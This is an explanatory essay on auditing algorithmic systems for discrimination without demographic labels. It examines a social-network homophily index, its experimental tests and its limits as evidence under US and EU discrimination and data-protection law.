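Homophily is the tendency of people with shared characteristics to be connected to each other. Sociologists have found it in friendships, marriages, working relationships and online networks. According to a 2001 review by Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook, which Liu and colleagues cite, homophily in people's personal lives is strongest for race and ethnicity, followed in rough order by age, religion, education, occupation and gender.

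This order suggests that a social network will be more useful to an auditor who suspects racial bias than to one who suspects sex discrimination. The list omits disability, and the order varies from one network to another. A network of colleagues may follow departments more closely than race, and a dating network consists largely of links between men and women.

A hiring model is supposed to take education and occupation into account. Friends tend to be similar in both, so the model's decisions will cluster among friends even if it treats every race alike. Networks also form clusters for reasons that have little to do with shared characteristics. For example, people who already have many connections attract more.

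### From friendships to an index

The calculation begins by giving each person a position, like a place on a map, so that people who know each other end up close together. Liu and colleagues mostly use a method called Laplacian Eigenmaps, which chooses the positions *z* that make

Σ aᵢⱼ × ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

as small as possible. Here aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between persons *i* and *j* (zero if they have none), and ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ is the distance between their positions. A further condition stops the method from putting everyone at the same point. Two people who have never met can still end up close together if they have many friends in common.

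The auditor has to choose how many dimensions the map has, usually more than two, but the choice need not be exact. Liu and colleagues created artificial networks from groups of 100 people, in which two members of the same group had a 20% chance of being connected and two members of different groups had a 5% chance. The pattern was still visible on a 16-dimensional map when there were three groups, and an eight-dimensional map largely recovered the groups when there were 16.

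The method next measures how similar two people are by comparing their directions from the centre of the map. It rescales the results so that the most similar pairs score 1 and the least similar score 0, then divides each person's scores by their total. This produces a table of weights called a kernel, *K*, in which every column adds up to 1.

The method then replaces each person's outcome with an average of everyone's outcomes, weighted by similarity:

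average = *Ky* ÷ *K*1

The list *y* contains each person's outcome, which is 1 if the model selected them and 0 if not. For each person, *Ky* adds up the outcomes using that person's weights, and *K*1 adds up the weights.

Four people apply for two jobs. Ana and Ben are close friends, as are Chloe and Dan. Ana also shares some friends with Chloe, and Ben shares some with Dan. The middle columns show the weights each person gives to the four outcomes, and the last two show the resulting averages.

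| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | If the model selects Ana and Ben | If it selects Ana and Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dan | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The averages differ a good deal if the two jobs go to close friends, but everyone has the same average if the jobs go to Ana and Dan, who are at opposite ends of this small network.

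The last step summarises how unequal the averages are, using a generalised entropy index, a type of measure that economists developed for incomes:

*F* = 1 ÷ [α(α − 1)] × Σ (wᵢ ÷ *W*) × [ (xᵢ ÷ μ)^α − 1 ]

In this formula, xᵢ is person *i*'s average, wᵢ is that person's total weight from *K*1, *W* is the sum of those totals, and μ is the weighted mean of the averages. The auditor chooses the exponent α, which controls how strongly the index reacts to very high values. The index is zero if all the averages are equal. Moving some of the benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers the index, and doubling everyone's outcome leaves it unchanged.

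With α = 2, the formula gives half the variance of the averages divided by the square of their mean. The proofs by Liu and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their values are twice what their formula gives. The calculations below follow the proofs. Two readings can be compared directly only if both use the same version.

On this scale, the index is 0.36 if the model selects Ana and Ben and zero if it selects Ana and Dan. Selecting any two of the four people produces a total inequality of 1. For Ana and Ben, 0.36 of that total lies between different parts of the network and the other 0.64 lies among similar people. Liu and colleagues prove that total inequality always splits this way if the columns of *K* sum to 1, which gives the index a firmer basis than an arbitrary clustering score.

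The index is easy to confuse with individual fairness, an older idea that also relies on similarity between people. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, where "similar" usually means equally qualified. In the network method, "similar" means close in the network, and the aim is to stop favourable outcomes from concentrating in one part of it.

### What happens when the groups are known

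If the auditor knows everyone's group, the index becomes an ordinary comparison between groups. The auditor gives each pair of people in the same group a weight of 1 divided by the group's size, and every other pair a weight of zero. Each person's average is then their group's selection rate.

In the first section's hiring example, everyone in group A has an average of 0.3 and everyone in group B has an average of 0.5. The mean is 0.4 and each average is 0.1 away from it, so the index is (0.1 ÷ 0.4)² = 0.0625. The index would be the same if the model had favoured group A, so it does not show which group lost out. To determine that, the auditor has to locate the low averages in the network and then find out who is there.

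Real friendships cross group lines, which lowers the reading. Suppose people in the hiring example give three-quarters of their weight to their own group and a quarter to the other. The averages become 0.35 and 0.45, and the index falls from 0.0625 to about 0.016. With two groups of equal size, if *p* is the similarity between members of the same group and *q* the similarity between members of different groups, then

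reading = [ (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*p* + *q*) ]² × true value

An auditor who uses a network with only moderate homophily will therefore miss most of a disparity. The auditor could correct for this with *p* and *q*, but calculating them requires knowing who belongs to which group. Weighting by BISG probabilities similarly misses racial differences in treatment among neighbours who share a surname.

### Friendships with other causes

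Liu and colleagues also calculated how far other causes of friendship could distort the index. They assume two groups of equal size and a system that gives half the population a favourable outcome. Each of the other causes must divide people into sets of equal size. In this calculation, *p* is the strength of similarity due to the protected attribute and *q* is the most that all other causes together can contribute. If *D* is the true value of the index, the reading lies between

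[ *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*) ]² × *D*

and

*D* + [ *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*) ]² × (1 − *D*)

Suppose the success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and the protected attribute and the other causes are equally strong. The true value is (0.4 ÷ 1.0)² = 0.16. Each person's average is halfway between their group's success rate and the average that the other causes alone would give.

The index is lowest when the other causes connect everyone evenly. Each person's average then moves halfway towards the overall rate of 0.5, so the group averages become 0.6 and 0.4 and the index falls to 0.04. The index rises to its highest value, 0.37, when the other causes connect people only to others with the same outcome. A successful member of the favoured group then has an average of 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and 1, while an unsuccessful member of the other group has an average of 0.15.

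The table gives the range for this case, for a system with no disparity, and for one exactly at the four-fifths threshold.

| Success rates | True value | Range if *p* = *q* | Range if *p* = 3*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.06 |
| 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.26 | 0.007 to 0.07 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

If the protected attribute is as strong as all the other causes together, a reading of 0.1 could come from a system that treats the two groups identically or from one that selects one group more than twice as often as the other. If the protected attribute is three times as strong, the ranges for these two systems no longer overlap. In general, the ranges separate only if *p* ÷ *q* is greater than the sum of the two success rates divided by their difference. For rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the protected attribute must be more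 than 2.5 times as strong as all the other causes together. At the four-fifths threshold, it must be more than nine times as strong.

Few real networks are likely to meet that condition for race. A hiring model can come close to the upper end of the range without any racial bias. If the model favours graduates, and graduates mostly befriend other graduates, favourable outcomes will cluster in the network because of education. The auditor could not tell from the high index reading alone whether race played any part.

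### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues tried the method on four public networks with known group labels, which they used mainly to check the results. Assortativity, in the last column, measures homophily. It is 1 if every link joins two members of the same group and about zero if links are unrelated to group membership.

| Network | Members | Links | Attribute | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
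| US political blogs, 2004 | 1,222 | 19,024 | Liberal or conservative | 0.81 |
| Email at a European research institution | 339 | 7,066 | Department (8) | 0.72 |
| Last.fm users in Asia | 2,785 | 17,017 | Country (9) | 0.90 |
| Deezer users in Europe | 1,090 | 3,623 | Gender | 0.02 |

None of these tests involved race. The closest attribute tested was country, but people in different Asian countries have fewer chances to meet than people of different races in one American city, so friendships probably divide more sharply by country than they would by race in that city.

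The first experiment used the blogs and the email network. The researchers invented decisions that gave every favourable outcome to members of certain groups. A program with access to the network but not the groups then changed as few decisions as possible, without increasing the total number of favourable ones, until every member's similarity-weighted average reached a minimum level, which the researchers set as high as possible. Inequality between the real groups fell from 0.85 to 0.04 among the blogs, with 32% of the decisions changed, and from 2.45 to 0.09 in the email network, with 29% changed.

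These falls show that the similarities captured the groups well in both networks. But the starting point was extreme, since some groups had every favourable outcome and others had none. A hiring model that selects 30% of one group and 50% of another produces a much fainter pattern. The experiments also tested whether the index can help spread outcomes more evenly, which is easier than measuring an existing gap because the program only had to move favourable outcomes around the network. An auditor needs to know how large the gap is, and the experiments did not compare the index's readings with known gaps.

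The changes also had side effects. Blogs with few links were more likely than others to have a favourable outcome afterwards. In the email network, well-connected people generally did better. Either pattern could create a new kind of unfairness in a real hiring process.

The second experiment concerned the spread of information, such as news of a job opening. An organisation tells a few people, who may pass the news on to friends, and wants it to reach every group. Liu and colleagues chose the first recipients one by one, each time picking the person who most improved the lowest similarity-weighted chance of hearing the news. They compared this with three alternatives: reaching as many people as possible, helping the individual least likely to hear, and dividing the network into communities by computer and helping the worst-off community.

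The group-free method produced the least inequality among the blogs for any number of first recipients. On Last.fm it did so with more than ten recipients, and in the email network it usually did so with more than twenty. Dividing the blogs into communities worked very badly because several of the detected communities were tiny and isolated, so the news was unlikely to reach them. A version that added up the benefits to all communities, instead of counting only the benefit to the worst-off, did much better and roughly matched the group-free method on Last.fm when there were many recipients. The group-free method's advantage over community detection therefore depends partly on which version it is compared with.

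In the third experiment, a recommender system had to show each artist equally often to different groups of users while still suiting individual tastes. On Last.fm, the group-free method balanced these goals better than treating every user as a separate group, but worse than a system that knew each user's country. Community detection did about as well, because friendships on Last.fm follow national borders so closely that a standard algorithm could largely recover users' countries from them.

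That result also weakens the method's claim to privacy. Liu and colleagues describe the method as reasonably respectful of privacy because it never infers anyone's group, though they acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee. But the method is most accurate in networks where the similarities reveal the most about people's groups, and in a network like Last.fm's, anyone who holds the table of similarities could probably work out the groups with little effort.

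On Deezer, neither network method did better than the approach that ignored groups, and both did much worse than a system that knew users' gender. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network being too sparse, since people mostly use Deezer to listen to music. The average user in their data had about 6.6 connections, compared with 12.2 on Last.fm. But the assortativity of 0.02 is probably the more serious problem, because more connections will not help if friendships have almost nothing to do with gender.

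Two choices made the tests easier than an audit would be. In three of the networks, the researchers kept only people with at least five connections, but an auditor could not exclude applicants for having few friends online. The researchers also describe removing groups with fewer than 100 members from all four networks, although the email network, with 339 people in eight departments, cannot have met that rule. The groups that discrimination law protects are often small minorities, which would be the hardest to detect and would have little effect on the index because it weights groups by size.

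For the information experiment, the researchers reported the number of map dimensions that most reduced inequality between the known groups. An auditor without group labels could not choose this number that way, but other settings gave similar results, and some methods can choose the number from the network alone.

### When the platform changes the network

A platform's software also influences who becomes friends with whom. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) simulated five algorithms that recommend new connections and found that some of them kept increasing the proportion of links within groups, which made the network more segregated. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) points out that ordinary measures of homophily cannot distinguish people's own preferences from amplification by such algorithms.

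Anyone who uses the index to monitor a system over time could mistake a change in the network for a change in the system. Suppose a job-recommendation model has success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 for two equal groups, and members of the same group are twice as similar in the network as members of different groups. By the formula for links across groups, the index is about 0.018. If the platform's friend suggestions raise that similarity ratio from two to four, the index more than triples, to about 0.058, even though the job model has not changed.

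Geographers have a similar difficulty with Moran's I, a much older measure of whether neighbouring places have similar values. It also needs no groups, and Liu and colleagues note that it is easy to calculate but its values are hard to compare between networks. An auditor comparing two hiring models should therefore run both on the same people, with the same network data from the same date.

Most organisations have no suitable network. An employer may have a record of emails among its staff, which could help to test a promotion model, but it has no such record for job applicants. Lenders and landlords usually have no such record for their applicants either. The method is mainly useful to social media companies and professional networks, which could apply it to their advertising and recommendations.

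Later research has done little to settle how accurate the index is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, train models on network data without demographic information and report less unfairness than competing methods on three datasets, with comparable accuracy. They aim to build a fairer model, so they do not provide a way to measure the disparity in an existing one. *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks* (2025) addresses the same problem of spreading information, but goes back to labelling a disadvantaged group. No published study seems to have independently tested the index against people's recorded race.

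### A test of simpler measures on Twitter

Researchers have tested other group-free measures that ignore friendships. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two people's outcomes divided by twice the mean. Another is the share of all benefits that goes to the top 1%. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, examined whether these measures rise and fall with gaps between demographic groups.

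In principle, the Gini coefficient and the gap between groups can change independently. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with six people in two groups of three, whose outcomes have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If a person in one group swaps outcomes with a person in the other, the gap between the groups can disappear while the coefficient stays at 0.25. If better-off people instead give something to worse-off members of their own group, the coefficient falls to 0.21 and the gap stays the same.

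To see what happens in practice, the researchers used Twitter accounts that earlier work had matched to US voter records, which gave the users' race, gender and age. For each day of 2021, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were distributed among about 174,600 authors, and how much the average number per author differed between groups. They calculated the rank correlation between these two measures, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and about zero if they are unrelated. The correlation reached 0.61 for groups defined by a single attribute and 0.78 for groups defined by two, such as race and political affiliation.

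The correlations were weaker for a measure that compares the lowest group average with the highest, as the four-fifths rule does. The correlation was not significant for political affiliation alone.

A few very popular tweets could explain much of this. If one author receives a million likes in a day, the top 1% share rises, and so does the average for that author's race, gender and age group. That would happen even if Twitter's software treated everyone alike. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate ordinary differences in popularity from unfair treatment, and that their results do not show that reducing one kind of inequality reduces the other. A company could reasonably use the Gini coefficient as a warning sign when it changes its software, but a high value on one day is very weak evidence of the size of a racial gap.

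### Finding clusters and protecting the worst-off

Where there is no social network, an auditor can search for clusters of similar people whom the system treats badly. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried this on DUO's fraud check, using a tool from Algorithm Audit. The tool starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which outcomes vary most. It sets aside a fifth of the data to test the final clusters, because the worst of several clusters will look bad even if the differences are due to chance. Among the 214,599 students with a risk score in 2014, it found three clusters. The profile rated 50% of students in the worst cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Students in the worst cluster were more often in vocational education and tended to live closer to their parents.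 Using totals from Statistics Netherlands, the researchers estimated that 41% of them had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other clusters. The tool formed its clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO used to calculate the scores, so it was almost bound to find a cluster with high scores, even if the profile had no connection with ethnicity. The researchers could see that connection only by using the official statistics, and they accept that the tool alone cannot establish unlawful discrimination. Auditors can use it to decide which combinations of characteristics to investigate. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm*, also let a computer divide people into groups, but they then train a separate model for each group to improve its accuracy.

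Another family of methods tries to protect the worst-off group without identifying its members. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that distributionally robust optimisation repeatedly finds the mix of cases on which a model performs worst and trains the model to do better on it. Adversarial reweighting uses a second model to give more weight to the cases that the first gets wrong. Both assume that a disadvantaged group will be among the cases with large errors. But a model also makes large errors on mislabelled cases, and adversarial reweighting in particular may concentrate on those. Luo and colleagues reduce this problem by connecting cases that would change the model in similar ways during training and spreading the extra weight across them, so that a single mislabelled case gets less of it. For discrimination law,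 the greater difficulty is that these methods usually aim for equal accuracy, as *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* notes. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal selection rates, since a hiring model could make ten mistakes among 100 applicants from each of two groups and still select 30 people from one and 50 from the other. These methods also produce a new model instead of a measurement, so an organisation still has no figure for the disparity before or after using them.

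## What a group-free result can prove in law

A group-free measure can show that a system's favourable decisions cluster in one part of a social network, but discrimination law requires a claimant to connect a disadvantage to race, sex or another protected attribute. No US or European court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a group-free result can help make that connection, so its value as evidence depends on how well it fits the tests judges apply to other evidence.

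### A prima facie case in the United States

Section 703(k) of Title VII requires the claimant to show a disparate impact "on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The network index does not measure disparity by any of these characteristics. Suppose a hiring model selects 70% of the applicants from one town and 30% of an equal number from another, and friendships never cross between the towns. The index is then 0.16, regardless of the towns' racial makeup. Suppose also that the model selects Black and white applicants from the same town at the same rate. If half the applicants from each town are Black and half are white, there is no racial disparity. If Black people instead make up 80% of the applicants from the less successful town and 20% of those from the other, and the rest are white, the model selects 38% of Black applicants and 62% of white ones, a ratio of 0.61.

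The claimant would therefore have to find out the racial make-up of each town's applicants. But the claimant could then estimate the racial disparity from that and the two selection rates, without the index.

The index also does not show which group a practice disadvantages. Title VII protects white applicants as well as Black ones, but claimants must show that the practice disadvantages their own group, and applicants from either group could cite the same index value.

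An employer would probably attribute a high index value to class or region, and Title VII does not prohibit selection by either unless it has a disparate impact on a protected group. A claimant's expert could then calculate the index separately for graduates and non-graduates, which would remove much of the effect of education. But the effects of region, occupation and family wealth would remain, and each further split would leave a smaller and sparser network.

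The evidence might not even be admissible, because nobody seems to have published a test of the index against people's recorded race. The index is therefore closer to the untested photograph method in *Kaplan* than to BISG in *Clerveaux*.

The index could still help a claimant identify the practice responsible. If a platform ranks candidates and then filters them by location, an expert could calculate the index for the same people after each step. A sharp rise after the filter would be a good reason to demand the data behind the filter. The claimant would then need racial data or estimates to prove the disparity. They would also usually have to sue before getting access to the network.

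### "Particular disadvantage" in EU law

EU law is more flexible about evidence, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) point out in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that a claimant must still show a relevant link to a protected ground. Holstege and colleagues cite a typical example, *Elbal Moreno* (2012), in which the Court of Justice treated a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers as indirect sex discrimination because at least 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. Similarly, low scores in one part of a social network don't show a link to a protected ground without evidence of how many people in that part belong to a protected group.

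A claimant could reply that the index need not prove the whole case, because a court can presume discrimination from several facts taken together, as in *CHEZ*. Suppose a claimant shows that a platform's job advertisements rarely reach one part of its network, that most people there have a Turkish background, and that the platform refuses to explain how its software determines who sees the advertisements. A judge could reasonably presume indirect discrimination from these facts, and under *Meister* the refusal would count against the platform. Since the Danish housing ruling, it would not matter if the people affected came from several ethnic minorities instead of one.

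This reply is sound, but it works only if the claimant has separate evidence of who the affected people are. Comparing the clusters from the audit of DUO's student-finance checks with the official totals gives an idea of how much the two can show together.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
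| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If students in the same cluster had the same chance of a high-risk rating whatever their origin, these figures would imply that the profile rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk and 18% of the others, a ratio of about 1.5. The official totals gave a ratio of 2.0, although they compared students with a non-European background only with those of Dutch origin. The cluster estimate therefore correctly showed a higher rate for students with a non-European background, but probably understated the disparity because it left out differences within clusters. Such an estimate might be enough to shift the burden of proof in Europe, where the claimant does not have to show a gap of any fixed size. However, the minister had already made the official finding of discrimination when the study appeared, so the tool played no part in it.

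### Whether the index is "other data"

Article 4a allows an organisation to use sensitive data only if it cannot detect and correct the bias effectively "by processing other data". A platform already has data on its members' friendships, so a critic could argue that it must use the network index instead of asking members about their ethnicity. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives this argument some support, because it infers from the same condition in the old Article 10(5) that developers should consider alternatives to personal data as early as the training phase. A platform that never considered the index would also find it harder to explain in its records why other data would not be enough.

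The word "effectively" means that an alternative must work for the bias the organisation is looking for, so the organisation has to name that bias before it can judge whether sensitive data are necessary. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into a checklist. Its first question on sensitive data is whether the provider has identified the forms of bias it wants to detect, such as bias by gender, ethnicity or disability. If the platform wants to detect ethnic bias, a measure of clustering from any cause is a poor substitute for data on ethnicity. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), a presentation on the same problem, states that developers cannot test for bias against specific groups without data on those groups.

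The index is particularly weak near the four-fifths threshold, where the platform could tell a biased system from a fair one in only a few real networks. Correcting bias is even harder because the platform would not know which group to help or which input to change.

In most cases, then, a platform should still be able to show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary, even though the index exists. It could satisfy a cautious regulator by calculating the index first and recording why the result was inconclusive. The argument against necessity would be stronger if friendships followed ethnicity almost perfectly, but then the friendship data might itself be sensitive.

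### Whether friendships reveal sensitive data

A list of who knows whom is personal data, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to the index. Among other things, the platform must consider whether an audit is compatible with the purpose for which it collected its members' friendship data. Whether the similarity scores also count as special-category data is a harder question.

There are good arguments that similarity scores and friendships do not always count as sensitive data under Article 9. Liu and colleagues' method never assigns anyone to a group. A high similarity score between two people reveals nothing about either person's ethnicity to someone who doesn't already know the ethnicity of one of them. And if friendships were always sensitive data because friends tend to be alike, every email provider would need an Article 9 exception to store its users' contacts.

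The case law suggests the opposite. In the Lithuanian case on officials' declarations, the sensitive information came from a partner's name, a single link in a social network. Under *Meta Platforms*, it does not matter whether a company intends to learn anything sensitive. A platform also usually starts with some information, because some members state their politics, religion or origin on their profiles. It could use the scores to guess the same facts about those members' friends.

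The accuracy of such a guess depends on the network. Among the US political blogs that Liu and colleagues studied, the two sides were of similar size and the assortativity was 0.81, so about 90% of links joined blogs on the same side. Anyone who knew one blog's politics could predict those of a linked blog with roughly that accuracy. After *Lindenapotheke*, a probable inference like that is enough. The bloggers had made their politics public, so a separate exception may apply to them, but most people with a private list of friends have not. On Deezer, where the assortativity for gender was 0.02, the same calculation gives about 51%, little better than chance.

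Similarity scores are probably special-category data when they closely track ethnicity or politics and someone calculates them for that reason. The scores are useful for detecting ethnic bias only to the extent that they track ethnicity, but the more closely they do so, the more likely they are to fall under Article 9. If they do, a European platform would need an exception such as Article 4a for the index as well, and could no longer call the scores "other data". But the final reading is almost certainly anonymous, because it is a single number for a million members.

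### The methods compared

The table compares the methods as ways of measuring racial or ethnic disparities.

| Method | Data needed | Names a group? | Main error | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population figures | Published statistics and a known rule or input | Yes | The people counted may differ from those affected | Accepted in *Dothard*, limited by *Wards Cove* | General figures can suffice if specific ones are hard to get (*Schuch-Ghannadan*) |
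| Estimates from names and addresses | Names, addresses, census tables and decisions | Yes, as probabilities | Can hide or exaggerate a gap | Accepted in voting cases, not allowed in New York City's hiring audits | Almost certainly special-category data, with few public name tables |
| Judgements from photographs | Photographs, raters or software, and decisions | Yes, as others perceive it | Labels may not match self-reported race | Excluded in *Kaplan* because the method was untested | AI Act bans most software that infers race from faces, with an exemption for labelling datasets |
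| People's own answers | A questionnaire linked to decisions | Yes | Many people may not answer | Employers may ask, but most consumer lenders may not | Allowed under Article 4a if strictly necessary, or under another exception |
| Official statistics | Records that a statistics office can match to decisions | Yes | Rounding, missing records and broad categories | No national population register to match | Used in the DUO case, but private employers have no automatic access |
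| Encrypted calculation | Race data or estimates, and decisions | Yes | Same errors as the race data it uses | LinkedIn uses it internally | Usually still involves special-category data |
| Network index | A social network and decisions | No | Other causes of friendship | No known ruling | No known ruling, and the scores may be special-category data |
| Clustering of similar cases | The system's inputs and decisions | No | Clusters may have no link to a protected group | No known ruling | Researchers checked it against official totals in the DUO case |

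### A lender and a platform

Suppose a US car lender knows its applicants' names, addresses and payment histories but not who their friends are. It can screen its model by estimating race with BISG and comparing the gap in weighted approval rates with the gap BIRDiE estimates. If BIRDiE's gap is much larger, the weighted rates may understate the disparity. To correct the model, the lender can test several candidate models on the same past applications and choose one before using it on new applicants.

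In litigation, the lender or claimant should check the estimates of borrowers' race against a sample of borrowers who state their own. Regulation B allows asking borrowers their race if a court requires the information. If a claimant relied on the estimates alone, the lender could argue that errors in the estimates created the gap.

Like the recruitment agency in Antwerp, a European lender can use district figures for screening and ask a limited number of applicants about their ethnicity only if it needs to investigate or correct a gap. It can keep the anonymous totals for litigation. Neither lender should buy social-network data just to calculate the index. They would collect a lot of private information about applicants and their friends, and the evidence would be weaker than what they could get in other ways.

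A professional network already has data on its members' friendships, so it can use the index for screening. It could calculate the index for the old and new versions of its job-recommendation software on the same members and the same day, then investigate any large rise. This would be useful between fuller tests, especially in Europe. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* notes that many models keep learning after release, whereas a developer must delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The platform would still need a lawful ground for using the scores. A low reading would not prove that the software doesn't discriminate, so the platform should still run fuller tests from time to time.

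The network must also be independent of the system the platform is testing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius use the dating app Breeze to illustrate how AI can reinforce inequality through a feedback loop. On an app like that, users' likes create the network and also help determine whom the software recommends. A high reading might then show only that people who receive many likes tend to like each other.

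To correct its software, the platform needs to know who is losing out. It could ask a sample of members about their ethnicity and protect the answers with a system like LinkedIn's. It usually wouldn't need to use the answers to calibrate the index, because it could measure the disparity from them directly. Suppose 2,000 members answer, 200 of them from a minority, and the software recommends a good job to 20% of the minority and 30% of the others. That gap is about three times its standard error, so the platform can detect the disparity without the index.

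The same sample would be much better evidence in litigation than the index. The platform should still keep its old index readings once it expects a lawsuit. A claimant could ask for them and argue that the company ignored a warning, even if the readings do not prove discrimination.

### Groups the law does not name

The index would have more legal value if the law protected groups that it does not yet name. One motive Liu and colleagues give for their method is that ordinary tests overlook unnamed groups that may need protection. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) makes the legal case for protecting "algorithmic groups", which AI systems create or use when they make decisions about people. These include familiar groups, such as dog owners and video gamers, as well as people who move a mouse in a similar way or whose web traffic shares a pattern that no human would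 notice.

Wachter gives examples of decisions based on such groups. Dutch insurers have charged people more if their flat had a number such as 4A, and some lenders have turned down borrowers whose Facebook friends had failed to repay loans. Those borrowers were turned down because of their position in a social network, which is close to what the index measures. But current discrimination law offers them no remedy unless they can link that position to ethnicity or another protected attribute.

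Wachter accepts that these groups do not fit the usual reasons for legal protection. Dog owners have no history of oppression, and an algorithm's low score does not reflect a belief that they are inferior. She argues that the harm is still the same, because people lose access to work, credit or housing and can no longer plan their lives. A student who knows that a university selects by grades can study harder, but an applicant whose eye movements affect the score in a video interview can do little about it, even if the employer explains the system. Wachter calls such characteristics "artificially immutable", meaning that people cannot in practice change them because the system is opaque, vague or unstable, measures involuntary behaviour, or uses categories with no social meaning. She proposes that organisations should have to justify their data and inferences in advance, and that people should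 be able to challenge unreasonable ones afterwards.

One objection is that every selective system creates groups that do badly. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs can divide people into more than a million groups, and some will do very badly whatever the model's designers do. If every such group had a claim, a selective system would be lawful only if it could be justified separately for each one. A court would need a way to choose which groups matter.

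Wachter's test of personal control helps with that choice but does not settle it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that universities may select people for talent, which nobody chooses, while the law protects religion, which people can in theory change. Wachter answers that lack of control only raises the question of whether a decision is justified, which depends on the context. That is reasonable, but judges would have to examine a very large number of ordinary business decisions.

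It is also unclear whether algorithmic groups suffer lasting disadvantage. If one lender's model rejects someone because of an odd browsing pattern, another lender may approve them the same day. The case for protection would be much stronger if many lenders bought the same model and it kept rejecting the same people. Researchers could test this by running several companies' models on one set of applicants and counting how many applicants every model rejects. If the overlap were far larger than differences in the applicants' finances could explain, lawmakers could protect those people without first deciding what group they belong to.

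The Court of Justice is unlikely to extend the directives to new grounds by itself, least of all to groups such as video gamers. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), it refused to add even sickness to the grounds in the employment directive. In *Coleman* (2008), it protected a mother from worse treatment based on her child's disability, but repeated that the list of grounds was exhaustive.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose a more modest reform, a semi-closed list that names the main protected grounds but lets courts add similar ones. A driver could then challenge an insurance price based on postcode without proving that it disadvantages an ethnic group, and courts might gradually come to treat poverty as a suspect ground. They reject a fully open list because companies would not know which criteria they could safely use and courts would have to hear trivial complaints. Their proposal would still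 leave companies with some uncertainty, but judges could compare any new ground with the named ones.

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already contain semi-closed lists. Both mention property and social origin, which could help people whom a model treats badly because they are poor. But they mainly bind public authorities, so they would be more useful against a benefits agency than against a private lender. Even under a semi-closed list, a high index value would not be enough for a claim, because the court would have to know what the people in the disadvantaged part of the network had in common before it could decide whether that characteristic resembled a protected ground.
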